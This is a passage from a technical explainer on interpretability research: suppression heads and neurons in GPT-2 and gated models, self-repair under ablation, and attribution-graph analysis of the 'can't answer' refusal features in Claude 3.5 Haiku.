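The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. A head can add to self-repair even if its contribution to the right answer is still negative. For example, a head whose contribution goes from −2.0 to −0.5 has repaired 1.5. As a check, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using values from prompts with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", so their extra attention to "Mary" had come from the name movers' signal.

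*Backup heads* provide another part of the repair by a different mechanism:

| | Response when name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to her more | Lowers her logit |
| Backup head | Attends to her less | Raises her logit |

In the normal run, the name movers' output keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary", so the backup heads contribute little. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. A backup head is much like a suppressed unit, although an attention head's output is rarely exactly zero. Removing the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output changed most backup heads very little, so the prediction of "Mary" does not seem to be the signal that suppresses them.

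The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, L11H10 in the next layer has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 alone therefore causes L11H10 to suppress more, so the ablation underestimates the two heads' combined suppression.

### How self-repair distorts ablation scores

Self-repair also occurs beyond names and GPT-2 Small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. This is puzzling because nobody ablates a model in normal use, so parameters devoted to surviving an ablation would be wasted. Self-repair also makes it hard to decide whether to credit an answer to the layer that produced it in the intact model or to the layers that can produce it without that one.

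Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, across several families of models. They compare two quantities. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. The change in the logit after an ablation also includes the reaction of everything downstream. The difference between the two changes is the self-repair:

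self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation score is less than half of the head's contribution.

Copy suppression is one cause of such gaps, because an ablation that removes a head's support for a token also removes the suppressor's response to it. Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in small sets of MLP neurons, and the sets differed from prompt to prompt.

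Another cause involves no suppressor at all. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as rough.

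They had first assumed that self-repair was a learned mechanism, and this result made them more cautious. Some self-repair may just be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no real text would produce. The model can also compensate almost fully for a head's removal on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes it overcompensates, so that removing a helpful head raises the correct logit. A search that deletes every component whose removal does not lower the score would delete such a head.

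Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit finding is limited. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out even if an ablation understates their effects by half. Components near the threshold are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and either holding the normalisation factor fixed or patching only selected paths.

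Rushing and Nanda also offer a tentative explanation for backup heads, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which many layers refine. Several heads can move a name, and the first to do so removes the signal that the name still needs to be moved. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head moves the name. Two findings support this. The backup heads also move names on ordinary text, with no ablation, and they did so on the name task when given the earlier residual stream that the name movers read. But induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have such substitutes, so the hypothesis would cover only some of what a model does.

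### Copy suppression in other models

The evidence is weaker outside GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention-matrix test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative on the name task. They also saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. In larger models they found no head that performs copy suppression as cleanly as L10H7, although Llama models contain heads that tend to write the opposite of what they read.

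Copy suppression may also explain why some heads seem to protect facts. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues studied prompts whose text contradicts something the model learned in training. Some heads make the model more likely to give the learned fact. They conclude that these heads suppress copying in general, rather than recognising false claims, since strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. Amplifying such a head to make a model more truthful could therefore make it less truthful. In larger models, the heads' behaviour depended more on the subject matter.

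A broader kind of suppression appears in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. This reversal occurred on nearly every token. It was absent early in training and grew during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

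The correction applies to much of what a layer writes, whether or not it concerns a token in the context, so it is not copy suppression on a larger scale. GPT-2 contains L10H7 but shows no such pattern between neighbouring layers, so a model can have copy suppression without this correction.

### Why training might produce suppressing heads

McDougall and colleagues do not know why a model would devote a whole head to suppression. They discuss three theories and warn that a head may form for one reason but be useful for another by the end of training.

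One theory is that copy suppression may counteract a side effect of using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In models that do this, the current token's embedding directly raises the logit for predicting that same token next. But Pythia models use separate matrices and still show some copy suppression, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Another theory is that suppression corrects crude copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them, so early heads learn to copy them, and later heads learn to prevent excess copying. L10H7 suppresses function words least, which fits this theory because one "of" does not make another more likely. McDougall and colleagues point out that this is also consistent with the other two theories. They suggest examining checkpoints from training to see whether negative heads form together with copying. Dahiya and Blondin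 found that copying came first in Pythia, which supports the theory, but they did not test whether their suppressing heads respond to a prediction of the repeated name, as L10H7 does.

The remaining theory is that suppression reduces overconfidence, which is close to Wang and colleagues' idea that negative heads help the model hedge. The calibration results for L10H7 fit this theory, but results from small sorting models complicate it. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained transformers with one layer and two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, each head learned to copy its own range of numbers. When they removed lists with large gaps until the average gap was 2.2, one head's range shrank during training, and that head eventually switched to suppressing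 what the other copied.

That head made the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that suppression adjusts confidence to match accuracy, lowering it where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and raising it where the model is usually right. The comparison is limited because the suppressing and copying heads are in the same layer and read the same input. The suppressing head therefore cannot respond to what the copying head has just predicted, so it cannot carry out the second of the three steps McDougall and colleagues describe.

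Still, the experiment shows that a change in the training data can determine whether a suppressing head develops. Dahiya and Blondin propose testing language models in the same way, by changing the data or interfering with copying during training and then observing the effect on suppression.

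## Neurons that lower the probability of tokens

GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads and 98,304 MLP neurons, so researchers cannot study every neuron as closely as McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7. But a neuron is much simpler than a head. It always writes the same output vector, scaled by its activation, so researchers can use a single multiplication to find which tokens it can make more or less likely.

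### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

If w_out is a neuron's output vector and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then

direct effect on the logits = activation · (W_U · w_out)

The product W_U · w_out has one entry per token. It leaves out the final normalisation step and any effect the neuron has through later layers, so it works best for neurons in the last few layers.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. The table shows the product for three neurons, followed by three summary statistics for each column.

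| Token | Unembedding vector | Neuron A, output (−1, 0) | Neuron B, output (1, 0) | Neuron C, output (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | (4, 0) | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| love | (−1, 4) | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| war | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| the | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| of | (−1, −4) | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| *Variance* | | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| *Skew* | | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| *Kurtosis* | | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.7 |

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the rest. Skew is negative if those tokens lie below the rest and positive if they lie above. Neuron A lowers the logit of "1970" and changes the logits of all other tokens equally. If the logit of "1970" is 2 and the others are 0, the model gives "1970" a probability of 65%. An activation of 0.5 in neuron A lowers the logit of "1970" to 0 and raises the others to 0.5, which reduces the probability of "1970" to 13%.

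In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) use these statistics to sort neurons by their effect on the output. *Prediction neurons*, like B, have high kurtosis and positive skew, while *suppression neurons*, like A, have high kurtosis and negative skew. *Partition neurons*, like C, have high variance because they raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower another. One suppression neuron lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and one partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not.

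### Where suppression neurons appear and when they fire

Gurnee and colleagues examined five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random seeds. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of each model, and then there is a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

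The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of years, for instance, fires mostly just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. The models also contain several prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token. If their errors are somewhat independent, together they could produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them would alone.

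This resembles the hedging theory of negative heads, but the negative head L10H7 lowers whichever token the model is about to copy from the context, while a suppression neuron lowers the same set of tokens every time it fires. The calibration theory is based on when the neurons fire and how many of them share a set of tokens, which is weaker evidence than the ablations of L10H7.

### Neurons that remove the token they detect

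Some neurons suppress the current token in the residual stream, rather than a candidate for the next token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which use ReLU, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. According to Gerstner and Schütze's summary of the result, some neurons in early layers detect a specific token and then suppress it.

For example, suppose a unit vector e represents "cat" and the stream contains 2e. A neuron that reads along e and has the output vector −0.8e gets an activation of 2 and adds −1.6e, leaving 0.4e. If the model represents "the current token is cat" and "the next token will be cat" in similar ways, this also makes the model less likely to repeat the word.

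Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions in a text. They identified position-dependent neurons by measuring the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron fires. This measure takes into account where a neuron doesn't fire as well as where it does.

Gurnee and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-2's weights, where almost all neurons with a very high firing rate have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the model. Their weights suggest that they remove part of what they detect, but Gurnee and colleagues say they do not fully understand the pattern.

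### Changing confidence with little effect on any one token

A neuron can lower the probability of the leading token even if W_U · w_out is close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found the first example by looking for neurons with large weights, which training penalises. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th largest weights in the model but the most uniform effect on the logits. A last-layer neuron can affect only the output, so it was unclear what this neuron's large weights were for.

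The explanation is the normalisation step before the logits. Suppose the stream has length 3, and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. The new length is 5. After rescaling, the part that the matrix reads is only three fifths as large, so every logit shrinks by the same factor:

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 5, 2.5, 0 | 92%, 8%, 1% |
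| With the neuron | 3, 1.5, 0 | 79%, 18%, 4% |

The order of the tokens does not change, but their probabilities become more even. This increases the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so Gurnee and colleagues call the neuron an entropy neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation factor rose sharply, the rank of the correct token hardly changed, and the entropy increased. A neuron in the previous layer, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, had the opposite effect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that forcing a neuron to a high value doesn't show that the model uses it this way. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

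Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ablated such neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and measured how much of their effect passes through the normalisation. On repeated sequences, where an induction head makes the model confident, the entropy neurons lower that confidence. They also describe *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to how common the token is. An uncertain model tends to give probabilities close to the overall frequencies of tokens, and these neurons move its output towards or away from those frequencies. Their effect is spread over the whole vocabulary, so an analyst looking for a few outlying tokens would not recognise it.

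Gurnee and colleagues also describe neurons that suppress attention heads. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text when they have no information to move. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the output from attending to that token is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a neuron that directs a head's attention to the first token nearly switches the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the contribution of one such neuron in layer 4 to the input of a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

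### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

In GPT-2, the sign of an entry in W_U · w_out nearly settles whether the neuron raises or lowers that token, because the activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17. This is not true of gated neurons. The most widely used type is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. The whole block computes

MLP(x) = W_down · (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)),  Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

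where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a single neuron, the two factors are Swish(x_gate) and x_in, and their signs determine the direction of the output. Suppose the neuron's output vector raises the logit of "again" by 1 per unit of activation:

| x_gate | x_in | Swish(x_gate) | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | raises it |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | lowers it |
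| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | lowers it slightly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | raises it slightly |

The same neuron can therefore raise the probability of "again" in one context and lower it in another, so the skew of W_U · w_out no longer separates the two roles. Gerstner and Schütze applied Gurnee and colleagues' categories to OLMo-7B, an open model with gated neurons. To do so, they had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two input vectors, a method they describe as not very trustworthy.

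The cases in the lower half of the table also affect what counts as a neuron not firing. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron with a slightly negative gate value still writes something, and the amount grows with x_in. Its activation is close to zero only if x_in is close to zero, or if the gate value is close to zero or strongly negative.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* tests whether these small values matter. The experiment selected the neurons whose gate values were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution, about 1% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. It set their negative gate values to 0, so that a closed gate contributed nothing, as with a ReLU. The models became much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. A control did the same to the neurons closest to a bell shape. It had to change 20 to 50% of all neurons, depending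 on the model, to raise perplexity as much, but it left grammar largely intact. In Llama, the control did more damage than the first change on seven of eight other benchmarks, such as science questions. The difference suggests that the small negative values of the first group contribute specifically to grammar.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also informative by itself. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares the signs with 175 concepts and finds that they correlate with concepts despite the multiplication by the gate. The correlation doesn't show whether the neurons cause the model to represent those concepts.

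### Strengthening and depleting the direction a neuron detects

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing the output vector with the two input vectors, counting a pair as aligned if its cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5. A neuron strengthens the direction it detects if w_out points the same way as w_in (*enrichment*), and weakens it if w_out points the opposite way (*depletion*). Each class has a conditional form, in which the gate responds to a different direction. A conditional depletion neuron might reduce the direction for "review" only when the next word is likely to be a verb.

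The table applies this to all 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. It adds the variants that Gerstner and Schütze call atypical to their main classes.

| Class | w_out relative to w_in | w_out aligned with gate vector? | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | yes | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | no | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite direction | yes | 847 | 0.2% |
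| Conditional depletion | opposite direction | no | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | yes | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | no | 192,377 | 54.6% |

Neurons that strengthen what they detect outnumber those that deplete it by about nine to one, but the balance depends heavily on the layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they detect, but the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11, and most of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of layer 0, almost disappear, then return to around 25% in layers 11 to 17. Conditional depletion neurons peak later. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, they make up 17% of layer 9 (1,418 of 8,192 neurons).

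The last few layers lean only slightly towards depletion. The median similarity between w_in and w_out falls below zero there, but most neurons are not aligned enough to count as depletion neurons. Gerstner and Schütze think the late neurons may clear away information that the model no longer needs for the next token, but they had not yet tested this with ablations. In GPT-2 and OPT the order is roughly reversed, with neurons that remove what they detect mostly in the early layers, so findings from older models may not carry over to gated ones.

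Depletion also differs from lowering a token, because a conditional depletion neuron with an open gate moves the component it reads towards zero, whether that component is positive or negative. If the stream contains the opposite of "these", a neuron that reads "these" raises it. One neuron in OLMo-7B appears to do this when the stream contains predictions such as "nowadays", an alternative to "these days". Of the 410 suppression neurons that Gerstner and Schütze identified in OLMo-7B, only one belongs to either depletion class, though that count depends on their guess about each neuron's usual sign. The model's only two entropy neurons are both conditional depletion neurons in the last layer.

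### Why top-activating text is a poor guide to suppression

Researchers usually label a neuron or feature by running the model on a large amount of text, collecting the passages that activate the unit most strongly and describing what they have in common. A second language model often writes the description. This method shows when the unit fires. For the neuron that lowers the probability of years, the passages would mostly end just before a year, so a reader would probably label it "predicts years", the opposite of what it does.

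For gated neurons, the list of passages may also omit the most informative cases. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that lists examples separately for each of the four sign combinations, and demonstrates it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector points towards "again", while both input vectors point away from it.

| Sign of x_gate, x_in | Share of activations | Typical strong examples | Effect on "again" |
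|---|---|---|---|
| +, − | 67.7% | next word is "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" | lowers it |
| −, − | 17.3% | next word is or could be "again", as after "once" | raises it |
| +, + | part of the remaining 15% | no clear pattern | raises it |
| −, + | part of the remaining 15% | no clear pattern | lowers it |

In the most common case, the neuron may keep "again" from competing with similar adverbs. A label based on those passages would include "meanwhile" and "instead" but not "again", the word the neuron makes less likely. In the second row, "again" is already a likely continuation, so both readings are negative and their product is positive. The neuron then strengthens "again", although its weights make it a depletion neuron. This happens because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, whereas with a ReLU in the gate the neuron would write nothing.

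Activations in the second row never exceed 1.58, whereas the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. A list of the strongest activations, positive or negative, would therefore leave out the only cases with an obvious connection to "again". This neuron is a single example from a set that Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected it to be easy to interpret, so it does not show how common such cases are.

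### Labelling units by what they do to the output

Another approach is to label units by their effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two methods for doing this and compares them with labels from top-activating text. It evaluates the labels against both a feature's inputs and its effects. Combining all three methods worked best on both evaluations, so the two kinds of label seem to provide different information.

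Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, label sparse autoencoder features from weights alone. They multiply a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, as with neurons, and its encoder vector by the token embeddings. A feature's activation is never negative, so its output direction is fixed, unlike that of a gated neuron. They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

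To test the labels, Liu and Deng set semantic features to zero on the prompts where those features fired most strongly and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers they tested. For features with equally large outputs that were not labeled semantic, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13.

On average, only about a quarter of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 pass this test for output tokens. That share depends on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each criterion, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they varied them. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features pass in the early layers, and over half pass in the last one. The early features mostly recognise input tokens, and any effect they have on the output passes through later layers, which this method does not trace.

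The method can also miss suppression, because its similarity criteria use only the tokens that a feature raises most. Neuron A in the five-token example raises "love", "war", "the" and "of" equally, so its highest-scoring tokens have nothing in common. Its one clear effect is at the bottom of the list, so an analyst has to read both ends. Liu and Deng's ablation test would also fail to distinguish raising a token's logit from lowering it, because it compares the size of the change and ignores its sign.

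Labels derived from a unit's weights have the advantage of being available even when the unit does not fire on the prompt. An analyst can learn that a silent feature would have lowered the probability of "Mary" if it had fired. The label does not show how close the feature was to firing, or whether a suppressor kept it off.

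## The "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, make the model more likely to decline to answer. They are on by default when the model acts as an assistant, and a familiar name can turn them off. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this circuit with attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues had developed.

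### Building an attribution graph

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU returns 0 for any input below a learned threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged.

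The cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. However, if the model itself builds up the signal in several steps, the graph no longer shows those steps.

The imitation is also imperfect. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and left a reconstruction error of about 22%. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of every MLP output back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from Claude's own run. On that prompt, the resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as Claude, though not necessarily by the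 same mechanism.

With these parts frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its pre-activation:

pre-activation of t = sum of a_s · w_s→t over all nodes s with an edge into t

The weight w_s→t is the sum of the contributions from s to t along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, excluding routes through other features. One backward pass from t gives all the edges into t.

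When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again. The graph for Claude's prediction of "Sally" has a link from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph in four steps:

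1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each edge by the total entering the same node, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths.
4. Keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains.

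For example, if a feature receives edges of +5, +3 and −2, their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If that feature supplies 0.4 of the input to an output token, the path through the −2 edge has a strength of 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08. With the shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because step 1 ignores signs, an active suppressor is as likely to survive as an equally strong feature that raises its target. The researchers then group related features by hand and label each group, for example "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

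### An unknown name and a famous one

Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses when its prompt is not formatted as a conversation. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name, and it continued with "pickleball". This is reasonable for a model that predicts text, since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. But when a user asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer, the model apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of him. Anthropic trains the assistant to avoid guessing in such cases.

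In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport raise the logits of sports and compete with the "can't answer" features, which promote "I", the start of "I apologize". In other texts, the "can't answer" features fire where the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to respond.

The "can't answer" features receive input from features that fire on assistant dialogue, whatever the question, and from a group of "unknown name" features. The "unknown name" features respond to the tokens of the name and to a feature for first names. Neither input requires the model to have detected that Batkin is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default in any assistant dialogue, and the "unknown name" features whenever a name appears.

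If so, something has to turn these features off when the model knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answered with "Basketball". All the "can't answer" features were weaker than on the Batkin prompt or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan activated broader features for known entities and for questions with known answers, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features.

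The following made-up numbers show how this could work for a single "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1:

| Input to the "can't answer" feature | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| From assistant-dialogue features | +5 | +5 |
| From "unknown name" features | +3 | 0 |
| From known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −8 |
| *Pre-activation* | 8 | −3 |
| *Activation* | 8 | 0 |

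Here the known-entity features contribute −8 directly and also suppress the "unknown name" features, which would otherwise have contributed +3. Without the known-entity features, the activation would be 8, as for Batkin.

### What the graph for "Basketball" leaves out

The standard graph for "Basketball" omits the "can't answer" features that are at zero. It has one path from the Jordan features to basketball and a more general path from the word "sport" to the names of sports. These paths explain why the model chose basketball over other possible answers, but not why it answered instead of apologising.

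The missing part can matter even though the "can't answer" features need not lower the logit of "Basketball". Suppose that this logit is 4, that the logit of "I" is 1 without the "can't answer" feature, and that the feature's weight to "I" is 0.5. If we ignore all other tokens:

| "Can't answer" feature | Logit of "I" | Logit of "Basketball" | Probability of "Basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 27% |
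| 0 | 1 | 4 | 95% |

Suppressing the feature makes "Basketball" the likely answer without changing the logit for "Basketball". This differs slightly from the three-unit network in the comparison with programs, where the refusal unit suppresses the answering unit directly.

Pruning could also remove a "can't answer" feature that is only weakly active. A node's influence depends on the probability of the tokens it affects. When the refusal is well suppressed, "I" has a low probability, so a feature that mainly supports "I" gets a low influence score.

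Ameisen and colleagues give this circuit as a counterexample to their own assumption that only active features matter. They note that explaining why the model makes something up in a particular case requires finding out what kept the "can't answer" features off. The same limit arose in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the graph for a disguised harmful request could not show why the refusal features stayed weak.

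An analyst who already suspects a silent feature can add it to the graph. Its pre-activation is still a sum of edges, even if the total is below the threshold, so a backward pass from the feature shows what kept it off. Lindsey and colleagues found the inhibition in the Jordan case by building a graph around the "can't answer" features. But adding a feature reveals only its inputs from active features. In the made-up example, adding the "can't answer" feature would reveal the inputs +5 and −8, but not the missing +3, because the "unknown name" features are silent too. The analyst would have to add those features as well.

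Active suppressors do appear in the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that fire just before a particular word and lower its logit. One such feature lowers the logit of "Austin" when the model is about to name Austin as the capital of Texas. The researchers suspect these features regulate confidence, like the suppression neurons in GPT-2, but are unsure why they are so common.

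### Finding silent features with a second prompt

Adding features by hand works only if the analyst knows which ones to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing paired prompts about known and unknown names and focusing on features that fired on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so they appear in its graph, where the analyst can label them. The analyst can then look for the same features on the Jordan prompt and investigate what turned them off.

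This narrows the search from the 30 million features in the whole dictionary to at most 470 across the two runs, if each run has the average of 235 active features at the last position. Each remaining candidate also fires on at least one of two closely matched questions, which an arbitrary silent feature need not do.

But a feature that differs between the prompts may not affect the decision to answer. The prompts contain different surnames, so features that only detect "Jordan" or "Batkin" will also differ. It takes a graph or an intervention to separate these from the features that affect the decision. Like activation patching, the comparison also misses features that are inactive on both prompts, presumably including any that help the model refuse dangerous requests.

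The choice of pair reflects the hypothesis that familiarity with the name matters. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes attribution graphs somewhat less appealing, since the graphs are meant to let analysts explore a prompt without deciding in advance what to look for. They still expect contrastive pairs to be important in many future analyses, but want to develop methods that need less guidance.

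### Interventions in both directions

A graph describes the replacement model, so the circuit is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activations of whole groups of features in Claude and observing what the model wrote:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Raise the known-entity and known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
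| Michael Jordan | Inhibit the known-answer features | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Raise the "unknown name" features | The model does not refuse |

The Batkin result is the clearest. Raising the known-entity and known-answer features gave the model no information about Batkin, but it stopped the apology, and the model guessed instead. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model express uncertainty, which is weaker evidence than a full apology would have been.

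Lindsey and colleagues had not expected the result in the last row. The made-up numbers illustrate one possible reason. If the "unknown name" features add +3 on the Jordan prompt, the pre-activation of the "can't answer" feature rises from −3 to 0, which is below the threshold because the known-entity features still contribute −8. The failure is therefore compatible with the circuit, but the link from unknown names to refusal could also be weaker than it appears in the graph.

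More generally, the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism. In other experiments with the same method, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions miss part of the mechanism even when they target the right features. For instance, the error terms, which the interventions do not change, may carry part of the same signal.

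Such strong interventions are also harder to interpret. Suppose the known-entity features in the made-up example have a combined activation of 4 and a weight of −2 to the "can't answer" feature, which gives the −8 in the table. Setting them to 0 removes the suppression, and the "can't answer" feature returns to 8. Setting them to −4 instead contributes +8, so the "can't answer" feature reaches 16, twice its value for an unknown name. Features are never negative in a normal run, so the second experiment adds excitation that these features never normally provide. If the model then refuses, we learn the sign of the connection, but not whether its normal strength is enough to decide the answer.

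The way the researchers intervene also makes some confirmations uninformative. They compute the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer once and hold them fixed, so a change in one feature can't cause further changes within that range. Because the graph's edges come from the same vectors, one feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to agree with the graph as long as attention is frozen. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, such as the random sports it names for Batkin.

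### A false citation

Known-entity features can fire when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

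The Batson case resembles the Michael Batkin case. Assistant features and two features for unknown names activated the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features the researchers had identified earlier were active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened, and the model made up an answer. Activating the known-answer features more strongly had a stronger effect.

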